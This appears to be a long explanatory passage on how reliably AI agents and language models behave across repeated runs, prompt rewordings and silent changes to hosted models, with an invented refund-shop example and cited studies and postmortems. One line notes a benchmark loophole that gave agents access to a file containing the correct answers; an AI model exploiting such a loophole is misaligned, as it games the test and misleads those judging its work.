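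The rule that skips later tasks also turns one early failure into many flips in the same direction. These can't cancel out in an average, so averages in these experiments were much less steady than MemCode's. According to the paper, variation alone could move the share of tasks passed within two attempts by 6 points in either direction, while adding the simulated user raised that share by only 1.5 points with MiniMax M2.7.

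(The paper calls this share Pass@2, but it doesn't follow the formula for pass@k given above. The second attempt continues from the first and uses its error messages, so the two attempts aren't independent.)

### How small differences build up in an agent's work

An agent makes many decisions before it finishes, and two runs of the same task can diverge at any of them. Suppose two runs that have matched so far have a 99% chance of making the same next decision. The chance that they match through $n$ decisions is then $0.99^n$.

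| Decisions | Chance that two runs match throughout |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

If two runs agreed on each decision 99.9% of the time, they would still match through 100 decisions about 90% of the time. A small increase in agreement per decision makes a large difference over a long task.

One run of a refund agent might open the order record while another searches the policy, so the two then work from different information. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* examined this in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with tests to check the solutions. The runs covered three models and two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then used different strategies.

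The share of problems solved in a single run through the set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run the researchers picked. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation was over 1.5 points. The difference between two runs of the same agent would have a standard deviation of more than 2 points, so an improvement of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence of progress when it comes from comparing one run of each agent.

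Scores can vary more on a single task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on professional work in business software and ran each task three times. On a task about reimbursing expenses, Claude Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen scored lower on its other two runs. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 every time. Scores varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications and least on simple tasks that involved one, which fits the idea that runs have more chances to diverge when a task requires more decisions.

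Different paths can still lead to the same result, however. A refund agent can read the order first or the policy first and approve the same request either way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 37% of pairs of runs match throughout, and 90% of the pairs that diverge still end in the same decision. The decision would then agree in 94% of pairs. The 37% in the table measures how often the whole path repeats, and we can only learn how often the decision repeats by comparing the final decisions.

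The steps an agent takes may matter even when the outcome is the same. A clerk will find refunds harder to audit if the agent takes different steps each time, and one set of steps may cost more or include an action that another avoids.

### Scoring the consistency of agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure paths and outcomes separately. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They left out the other 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them.

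Each agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to 0, except for reasoning models that don't accept the setting, so those models' scores may partly reflect random sampling.

Twelve metrics cover four aspects of reliability. Consistency compares repeated runs. Robustness measures how well an agent handles faults, changed data formats and paraphrased instructions. Predictability compares an agent's stated confidence with its results, and safety measures how often and how badly it breaks rules. The overall score is the average of the first three. Safety is reported separately because an average could hide rare but serious harm.

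Four of the twelve metrics concern consistency, and each of them is 1 when the runs match perfectly.

| Metric | What it compares across runs |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether each run succeeded or failed |
| Trajectory, distribution | How often each type of action occurred |
| Trajectory, sequence | The order of the actions |
| Resource | Cost, time and similar quantities |

To compute the sequence score, the team counts the fewest insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one list of actions into the other, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose one run looks up the order, reads the policy and approves the refund, while another reads the policy, looks up the order and approves the refund. Both contain the same actions, so the distribution score is 1. Turning one list into the other takes two replacements, so the sequence score is 1 −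 2/3 = 1/3.

#### An error in the outcome formula

The outcome metric had a mistake in an earlier preprint, which four readers spotted. Let $\hat p$ be the share of a task's $K$ runs that succeeded. The spread of the results, measured as a population variance, is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. The preprint used the sample variance instead, which is larger by a factor of $K/(K-1)$, and divided it by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. For any task with mixed results, the score came to

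$$1-\frac{\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\hat p(1-\hat p)} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With five runs, this score is −0.25 whether one run failed or three. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, the software then replaced negative scores with 0. A task therefore scored 1 if all its runs agreed and 0 otherwise, so the average was the share of tasks whose runs all agreed.

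The final version divides the population variance by 0.25, the largest value it can take:

$$1-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{0.25} = (2\hat p-1)^2$$

| Successes in five runs | Old score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The old score had a simple meaning, but it treated one odd run in five as no better than an almost even split. The corrected score distinguishes them, though it depends on the number of runs. Its expected value is

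$$(2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

where $p$ is the task's true success rate. A task that really succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average. With 50 runs it would score 0.02. Princeton University defends the formula as a description of the runs the team observed rather than an estimate for all possible runs. That is a reasonable choice, but it means that nobody should compare scores from studies with different numbers of runs.

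#### What the corrected scores show

On the tracker, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents, which Rabanser and colleagues call low. An agent would score 0.87, for example, if all five runs agreed on 80% of its tasks and one run differed on each of the remaining tasks. It would score 0.55 if all five runs agreed on only 30% of the tasks and one run differed on each of the rest.

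Every agent scored higher for its mix of actions than for the order of those actions, with distribution scores from 0.77 to 0.90 and sequence scores from 0.58 to 0.78. This is direct evidence that agents often choose the same kinds of action but arrange them differently. Resource scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.81, which means that costs and times typically varied by about 20% to 40% of their average.

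Reliability improved less than accuracy over the 24 months of model releases the paper covers. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more.

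The results come from two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. A single task makes up almost 4% of the τ-bench set. The final version also closed several loopholes in the GAIA tests, including one that gave agents access to a file containing the correct answers. The most relevant finding for the refund shop may be that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations on τ-bench, although a model judged what counted as a violation.

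The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeded only 16.7% of the time, but its outcome consistency was 0.80, higher than that of ten other agents, because it usually failed the same tasks on every run. A refund assistant that got every decision wrong would have perfect outcome consistency and a pass^k of zero.

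## How small changes of wording change the answer

The repeated runs compared above kept the prompt fixed. In production the prompt varies constantly, because customers with the same claim to a refund rarely phrase it the same way, and the shop's team occasionally rewrites its system prompt. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's output when someone alters the prompt without changing its meaning.

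### Kinds of change, and whether the meaning survives

The headphones request can illustrate five common kinds of change.

| Kind | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Delivered: 5 March | DELIVERED - 5 March |
| Spelling and spacing | return my headphones | retrun my head phones |
| Synonym | return my headphones | send back my headphones |
| Paraphrase | I'd like to return my headphones. | Could you take back the headphones I bought? |
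| Order | Reply with Approve, Deny or Escalate | Reply with Deny, Escalate or Approve |

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) also tested padding, which puts extra characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around a prompt, and augmentation, which adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase.

Some edits that seem only to swap synonyms change the policy. The headphones arrived on 5 March, so a return window of "30 days" ends on 4 April, while a window of "a month" ends on 5 April. If the customer writes on 5 April, a model is correct to deny the return under the first wording and approve it under the second.

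Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. A model judge checked 100 examples of each kind of change on each benchmark. Three experts also labelled 35 examples each for the riskiest kinds, which were typos, deleted short words, and words merged or split. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information.

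Automatic similarity scores are a weaker check. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) used software to propose medical synonyms and kept the candidate with the highest similarity score. One replacement turned "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, into "stethoscope", the instrument.

Emphasis is a harder case. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same pairs of sentences and the same three labels, but some prompts stressed looking for support and others stressed looking for contradiction. The labels the models chose shifted measurably. In the refund shop, a perfect clerk should make the same decisions whether told "Check whether the request meets the policy" or "Look for any reason the policy excludes this request". But the second wording leans towards refusal, and if denials rise after the team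 switches to it, the team has arguably given an instruction without noticing.

The shop can test an edit to the prompt by having its clerk decide a set of old requests, including several close to the 30-day limit, under each version. If any decision differs, the two versions don't mean the same thing.

### Three measures on ten refund requests

Suppose the team sends ten old requests to the assistant with three equivalent system prompts, A, B and C. (All the decisions are invented.)

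| Request | Right decision | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Approve | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| 6 | Approve | Approve | Deny | Deny |
| 7 | Deny | Deny | Approve | Approve |
| 8 | Deny | Approve | Deny | Deny |
| 9 | Escalate | Deny | Escalate | Deny |
| 10 | Approve | Deny | Escalate | Deny |

The model gets seven of the ten requests right with each of prompts A and B, and six with prompt C. The *spread*, which is the best prompt's accuracy minus the worst prompt's, is 10 percentage points. The *worst-prompt score* is 60%.

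The *share of cases whose answer changes* is 50%, because the decision on requests 6 to 10 depends on the prompt. Kim and colleagues use the same measure. They count a case as changed if any two prompts give different answers, then divide the number of changed cases by the total.

These measures can give very different results. Prompts A and B have the same accuracy but lead to different decisions on half the requests. Request 10 adds to the share of changed answers without affecting accuracy, since all three prompts get it wrong.

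The worst-prompt score measures accuracy when everyone gets the same prompt, which suits a system prompt. Because customers choose their own words, a stricter measure is more relevant for their messages. The model answers only five of the ten requests correctly under every prompt, so accuracy would drop to 50% if each customer happened to use the worst phrasing for their request.

All three measures depend on how many prompts the team tries. An extra prompt can widen the spread or lower the worst score but never do the opposite, so figures from studies with different numbers of prompts aren't comparable. Random variation also inflates these figures. Assistant B from the previous section has an 80% chance of getting each request right. If the team ran it ten times on 200 requests with the same prompt, the best and worst runs would typically be about 9 points apart.

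### From GPT-3 to the models of 2025

Early language models were very sensitive to wording. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, worked best when the prompt contained a few solved examples. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) reports that GPT-3's performance varied drastically with the phrasing of the prompt and the order of the examples.

In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that formatting with no bearing on a prompt's meaning could change a model's output. Their paper, subtitled "How I learned to start worrying about prompt formatting", became a standard reference. *Flaw or Artifact?* reports that labelling the options in a set of science questions with numbers instead of letters completely reversed the ranking of four open models.

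Romanou and colleagues used six sets of multiple-choice questions to test the common assumption that larger and better-trained models would stop having this problem. The table shows how many points of accuracy a model lost under the most damaging variant of each kind of change, averaged over the six sets.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
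| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Size helps a great deal with padding, which lowered the smallest Llama model's score by over 20 points and barely affected GPT-5. It helps much less with typos, which lowered the score of every model in the table by 6 to 10 points. Paraphrases did almost no harm except to GPT-5. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

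A single kind of wording change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, so this sensitivity matters when a team is choosing a model.

The figures probably overstate the effect of wording somewhat. Each prompt ran only once, so the figures include run-to-run variation, and picking the worst variant in each group tends to pick unlucky runs. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look more sensitive to wording than it is in normal use. Both commercial models now have successors. Even so, the results count against the idea that scale alone removes the problem.

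Newer models may also be sensitive in different ways. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* mentions sensitivity to the requested output format, the available tools and how a conversation is divided into turns. All three apply to a refund assistant that can look up orders.

### Why equivalent prompts get different scores

Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and the last layer's hidden state determines the logits. Two prompts that express the same meaning in different words consist of different tokens, so their hidden states differ from the start.

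Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, worked out how far that difference could move the probability of the right answer. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two equivalent prompts, and $\pi(y\mid h)$ the probability of the next token $y$. For hidden states that are close together,

$$\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\approx\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)^{\top}(h_1-h_0)$$

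The gradient, $\nabla_h$, describes how strongly the log probability responds to a small change in each number of the hidden state. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then sets a ceiling on the size of the change:

$$|\Delta\log\pi|\le\|\nabla_h\log\pi\|\cdot\|\Delta h\|$$

Suppose the gradient has a length of 0.05 and the hidden states are 10 apart (both numbers are invented). The log probability can then change by at most 0.5. A drop of 0.5 would lower Approve's probability in the headphones request from 55.4% to 33.6%.

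Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 small open models, the largest with about 4 billion parameters. An image classifier they examined for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together over most of its layers, but the language models moved equivalent prompts further apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost 0 at the first layer to about 70 at the last. The ceiling rose even though the gradient shrank across those layers.

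A high upper bound allows a large change but doesn't show that one occurs, and the approximation may be poor at a distance of 70. Liu and Chu got more direct evidence by forcing the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, which reduced the measured sensitivity. Some reduction was to be expected because the later layers then had more similar inputs, but the result still supports the idea that hidden states are part of the cause.

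Typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, punctuation and capitals, and then by replacing one to three words with synonyms. Liu and Chu attribute this to the way the prompt is split into tokens, since a misspelled word can break into unfamiliar fragments, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens intact. This fits the large losses from typos in *Brittlebench*.

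In nine of the 11 models, the template (the fixed text around a question) explained more of the variation in logits than the question did. At temperature 0, a shift in logits changes the answer only if it changes which token has the highest logit. If a template adds 3 to the logits of all the options, their probabilities stay the same. But if a new wording of the headphones request lowered Approve's logit from 2.0 to 1.7 and raised Deny's from 1.6 to 1.8, the assistant would switch from always approving the refund to always denying it.

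#### Order as a shortcut

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They asked every question with the two names in both orders and balanced the test cases so that order was unrelated to the right answer, the fame of the items, or the model's estimates of their size. In every model, order was the strongest of the three surface cues they tested. The smallest Qwen model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured.

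Many of these models could state the correct numbers when asked separately, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain all the errors. Larger models relied more on their numerical knowledge, and step-by-step reasoning prompts helped models of every size. All ten models had 32 billion parameters or fewer, but a refund team could still check for the same effect by reordering Approve, Deny and Escalate in its system prompt.

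#### Interactions between words

The effect of one word often depends on another. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured this by hiding different combinations of words and recording how the model's score for the right answer changed. For two words, the interaction is

$$I=v(\text{both})-v(\text{first})-v(\text{second})+v(\text{neither})$$

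where $v$ is the score with only those words visible. Suppose a customer writes that a box is "not opened", and the score for Approve is 0 with both words hidden, 0.1 with only "not" visible, −0.8 with only "opened" visible and 0.9 with both. (These scores are invented.) The interaction is 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.6. The pair has a strong effect that neither word has alone. Adding the effects of all the single words and combinations to the score with everything hidden gives the model's actual score.

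Qin and colleagues applied this to 50 open models, using five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. When the answer changed between two templates, about half of the important interactions reversed direction. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the important interactions were unstable, meaning that they reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

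Two interactions can shift in opposite directions and cancel, so the customer gets the same decision as before. This hidden instability doesn't necessarily harm anyone, but it makes an unchanged answer weak evidence that the model processed two prompts in the same way.

Four factors lowered sensitivity in these models:

- fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good replies
- a larger model
- a dense design, in which every token uses all the parameters, as opposed to a mixture of experts
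- solved examples in the prompt.

All four mainly stabilised interactions between a few words. Interactions among many words were the least stable to begin with and improved little. Qin and colleagues suspect that, in mixture-of-experts models, a small change to the template can send the same question to different experts.

Solved examples are the easiest of the four for the refund shop to try, since it can't redesign its provider's model. In most of the models, the first example brought the largest improvement. The team would need to choose that example carefully, because a solved case that ends in a denial might make the assistant deny refunds more often.

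### Do better prompts vary less?

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for the words that make a prompt steady. They took 12,000 instructions, covering tasks such as programming, mathematics and creative writing, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, making 132,000 prompts including the originals. Qwen-plus answered them all, and Grok 4 Fast graded the answers from 1 to 100.

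For each instruction, Xie and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of its 11 scores. Instructions with higher means had smaller standard deviations, following the line

$$\text{mean}=93.60-1.083\times\text{standard deviation}$$

An instruction with a standard deviation of 5 would have a mean of about 88, and one with a standard deviation of 15 would have a mean of about 77. The standard deviation accounted for 70% of the differences in the mean between instructions.

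Part of this pattern, which the paper calls a scaling law, is arithmetic. If ten variants score 90 and an eleventh fails with a score of 20, the failure lowers the mean from 90 to 84 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 20. Scores also can't exceed 100, so an instruction with a mean near 100 has little room to vary.

Some variants did more than paraphrase. Of every ten, two added irrelevant background, such as historical trivia, and two added vague words like "roughly", which can change the task. Under the grading instructions, the judge also had to give different scores to answers that differed only subtly. The 132,000 scores therefore mix the effect of wording with changes in meaning, run-to-run variation and forced distinctions between similar answers.

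Xie and colleagues then compared the n-grams (sequences of *n* consecutive words) in the 3,247 instructions with high, steady scores with those in the rest. Specialist terms such as "algorithm" and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast" were more common in the steady group. This could simply mean that programming tasks get steadier scores than poems, so they also ran an experiment in which an automatic tool rewrote prompts to include such terms and directions, using 2,000 samples per task type. The table gives the model judge's scores for four of the six types.

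| Task | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Health | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

Scores became steadier for every type of task, but quality fell for health questions and creative writing. Rewriting the prompts also added requirements. In one example, a request for a function that sorts a list became a request for a particular sorting method. A narrower task has fewer acceptable answers, so scores became steadier partly because the task changed.

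Removing ambiguity from a refund policy is usually desirable. "Check whether the return is in time" doesn't specify which date to count from, and a new clerk might have misread it too. "Count the days from the delivery date to today, and deny if there are more than 30" would rule out counting from the order date.

The evidence from healthcare is thinner. Alkaeed tested five older models, including GPT-3.5 and the medical model BioBERT, on 100 medical exam questions per condition. The share of valid responses was 98% to 99% with the original questions, about 96% after changes to individual words, and 93% to 95% after changes to sentence structure. The paper's conclusion describes this as a fall in accuracy, but valid responses needn't be correct diagnoses. The fall is also only about five questions out of 100.

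One of Alkaeed's examples is more useful to a team in production. The prompt describes a 72-year-old smoker and asks for a diagnosis in JSON, a format that lets software find each item by its label. When the prompt's words changed, the model still correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease but changed the label "answer" to "My answer is". When the sentence structure changed, it wrongly diagnosed pulmonary oedema. Software that looks for the label "answer" would fail on both replies, including the one with the correct diagnosis.

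### Ten identical answers to each of two prompts

Repeating a prompt keeps its wording the same, so the wording has the same effect on every run, and averaging more runs doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of a recorded score, quality was 80 and the effect of wording was −4. With a perfect grader and no change of model, the average of a thousand runs would be close to 76, and you couldn't tell from those runs alone that the wording had lowered the score by 4 points.

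*When Stability Fails*, the gene-selection study, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of 127 genes with borderline statistical results and asked for the 20 most likely to be real findings. It ran each prompt ten times at temperature 0, and the answers to each prompt were highly stable.

The study then compared the lists from two similar prompts. One told the model to use both the size of a gene's effect and its statistical significance. The other told it to go mainly by size and use significance to break ties. The study measured the lists' overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

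| Model | Jaccard index | Genes on both lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.08 | 3 |

Someone who repeated only one of the prompts would have found Gemini's answers consistent, and would not have known that switching to the other prompt would replace 17 of its 20 genes.

However, the second prompt changes the ranking rule, so the two don't mean the same thing. Gemini's lists may differ because it followed both instructions, and Claude's may match perfectly because it ignored the change. Agreement between prompts also doesn't prove that the answers are correct. On another ranking prompt in the same study, none of the 20 genes Claude listed appeared in the table. The study is therefore poor evidence about paraphrases, but it does show that stable answers to a repeated prompt can't be used to predict what a slightly different prompt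 would produce.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the grader?

*Flaw or Artifact?* argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid grading. Many benchmarks either search a model's reply for a fixed pattern or skip the reply and check which answer option the model gives the highest probability. A correct answer in an unexpected form then counts as wrong, and a new prompt can change the form of many answers at once.

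The full comparison covers seven models, six benchmarks and 12 templates. Under the rigid method, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% on the science questions mentioned above, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judge compared each reply with the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to about half a point, and the ranking of the models became much more consistent across templates.

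Grading by rules can work just as well if the rules are good. On mathematics problems, where the grading software recognised equivalent expressions, the results were about as steady as with the model judge. (Judges are also sensitive to the wording of their own prompts, which is a separate source of error.)

People then checked a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model's answers under all 12 templates.

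| Benchmark | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52% |
| All six together | 73% |

The paper takes these figures as evidence that templates hardly matter. In the same figures, correctness depended on the template for 27% of the questions and almost half of the hardest ones. Rigid matching can't explain this, because humans graded the answers.

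Both readings can be true because the spread can stay small while many individual answers change. The 27% also depends on having 12 templates. If Gemma 2's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge sample was close to its overall 90%, the reported agreement implies that two randomly chosen templates would produce one right and one wrong answer on only around 4% of questions.

Later results support part of the argument. Paraphrases lowered scores by less than a point for most of the models in *Brittlebench*, which fits the claim that average scores change little with rewording. But the typos in *Brittlebench* altered the questions themselves, while *Flaw or Artifact?* varied only the instructions and the answer format, so it can't show that the losses from typos are just grading artifacts. Part of those losses could still come from a grader that expects a single letter and misses some correct answers.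 Liu and Chu found changes in token probabilities, which arise before a reply is graded, but they studied much smaller models, and such changes don't necessarily alter the answer.

Rigid grading probably accounts for most of the large swings in older studies. Beyond that, rewording has a small effect on average scores, typos have a larger one, and many individual cases still change with the prompt.

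It makes sense to call a formatting failure an artefact if the aim is to measure what a model knows, but the failure may still matter to a customer. The refund software acts on the first word of the reply, so if a new prompt makes the assistant begin with "Decision: Approve", the refund may not go through, even though a lenient judge would pass the reply. The shop should therefore grade the decision as its own software reads it and, separately, as a person would.

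### The team's prompt and the customers' words

An edit to the system prompt applies to every customer at once. If the shop handles 5,000 requests a day and a new version changes 4% of decisions (invented numbers), 200 requests a day would get a different decision.

To measure the effect of a prompt edit, a team can send the same stored requests with the old prompt and the new one, then count the decisions that changed in each direction. It also has to send the requests with the old prompt a second time, because some decisions would have changed without the edit. Comparing the week before the edit with the week after is a poor measure because the requests differ too. If the team records the prompt version with each reply, it can later find the customers affected.

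Customers' wording varies in a less orderly way. It depends on who is writing, on what device and in which language they feel at home, and also on what they are asking for. A difference in accuracy between two groups of customers can therefore come from their phrasing, from their cases, or from both. Suppose a clerk checks decisions for customers who write on computers and on phones, and the team then corrects only the spelling in the phone messages and resends them. (The results are invented.)

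| Requests | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| From computers, as written | 90% |
| From phones, as written | 84% |
| From phones, spelling corrected | 88% |

Correcting the spelling recovers 4 of the 6 points. The other 2 might come from other differences in wording, such as shorter messages with fewer details, or from harder requests. For example, phone customers might ask about late returns more often. The team can check this by comparing requests of the same type. It can also add typical phone typos to the computer messages and see whether accuracy drops by a similar amount.

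A clerk should check the corrected messages, because a rewrite can add or remove facts. If a model does the rewriting, it may also standardise the language and make the requests easier. Romanou and colleagues suspect that their paraphrases did this. Their experiments used altered exam questions, so the drop of 6 to 10 points they found from typos can't be used to estimate the gap between real groups of customers.

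Once the team finds that spelling causes the gap, it knows what to fix. The gap is still harmful because phone customers get more wrong decisions, and people who write in a second language or have dyslexia could too.

Phrasing can also distort comparisons over time. If an advertising campaign brings in more phone customers, their phrasing can lower the assistant's average accuracy even though the prompt and model haven't changed.

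## When the hosted model changes and its name does not

Every request from the refund shop includes a model name, and the provider decides what runs under that name. The assistant's decisions can therefore change from one week to the next even when the shop's prompt, settings and customers stay the same.

### What can change behind the name

| Part of the service | How it might change |
|---|---|
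| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The provider trains the model further or replaces it |
| Hidden instructions | The provider edits text that it adds to every prompt |
| Routing | Some requests go to other servers or to another model |
| Numerical precision | The provider stores the weights with fewer digits (quantization) to save money |
| Hardware | Part of the traffic moves to another type of chip |
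| Filters | A safety check blocks or diverts some requests |
| Faults | A bug or a wrong setting damages some replies |

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, got a modified system prompt, and these hidden instructions caused trouble. The explanation was rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. Filters and routing can also affect requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page describes checks that reroute some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. When OpenAI wrote the page, only a test version of its command-line tool told users that their requests had been rerouted.

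A team can often choose between an alias, which the provider may point at a newer model at any time, and a dated version, which refers to one release. For example, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) used the dated claude-sonnet-4-20250514 and the undated gpt-4o-mini. An undated name may stay on the same release for months, but a team can't tell from the name alone whether it has.

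Using a dated model version protects the shop from an unannounced upgrade. The hidden instructions, routing, numerical precision, hardware and filters can still change, and a bug in the serving software can also make the model's replies worse.

A host sometimes changes even the weights without changing the model's name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites the public changelog of Together AI, a company that hosts open models. In January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It also redirected DeepSeek-V3-0324, whose name includes a date, to DeepSeek-V3.1. Together AI published both changes, but a customer who didn't read the changelog would have seen only the old name.

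### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three separate faults that degraded Claude's replies between early August and mid-September 2025. The faults overlapped for part of that time.

One was a routing fault that, from 5 August, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming feature, support for prompts of up to a million tokens. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

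From 25 August, a wrong setting on TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted the output of three models. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Replies to English questions could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.

The hardest fault to find was in the step that picks the next token. Two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could identify different tokens as most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes excluded from selection. Anthropic had noticed this at temperature 0 in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. A fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.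 The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed this fault in Haiku 3.5 but couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect that many people, because each person sends many requests. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual requests weren't independent, because follow-ups to a misrouted request tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had a long run of bad replies and others had none.

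Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Two companies using different platforms could therefore have reached different but correct conclusions about the same model's quality in the same week.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a benchmark can still record a correct final answer. The company also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had trouble finding examples to reproduce.

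User reports were hard to interpret too. Early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Later ones described different symptoms on different platforms, so they didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's routine traffic change.

In an earlier status notice, which Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic referred to "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That phrase fits 0.8% better than 16%. Anthropic also states in the post-mortem that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders cannot check this from the post.

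### Three more changes in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to changes in the software around the model. Anthropic says the API was unaffected.

| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Faster replies that users found less intelligent |
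| Bug in clearing old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive behaviour in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one coding evaluation |

Anthropic had tested the word limits for several weeks and found no regression. It saw the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. According to InfoQ (2026), many staff were also using builds of Claude Code that differed from the public one, which helps explain why they didn't notice the problems.

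Some customers had better evidence than their impressions. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 stored Claude Code sessions, which found that the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing first. The post-mortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit. Laurenzo could compare the agent's earlier and later behavior only because she had kept the old sessions.

### How a small fault disappears in an average

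Suppose a fault hits 1% of the refund shop's requests and lowers accuracy on them from 90% to 50%. The average falls to 0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 50% = 89.6%, a drop of 0.4 points. To see how many graded answers the team needs to detect it, let $p$ be the accuracy before the fault and $d$ the drop:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}=\frac{7.84\times 0.18}{0.004^2}\approx 88{,}000$$

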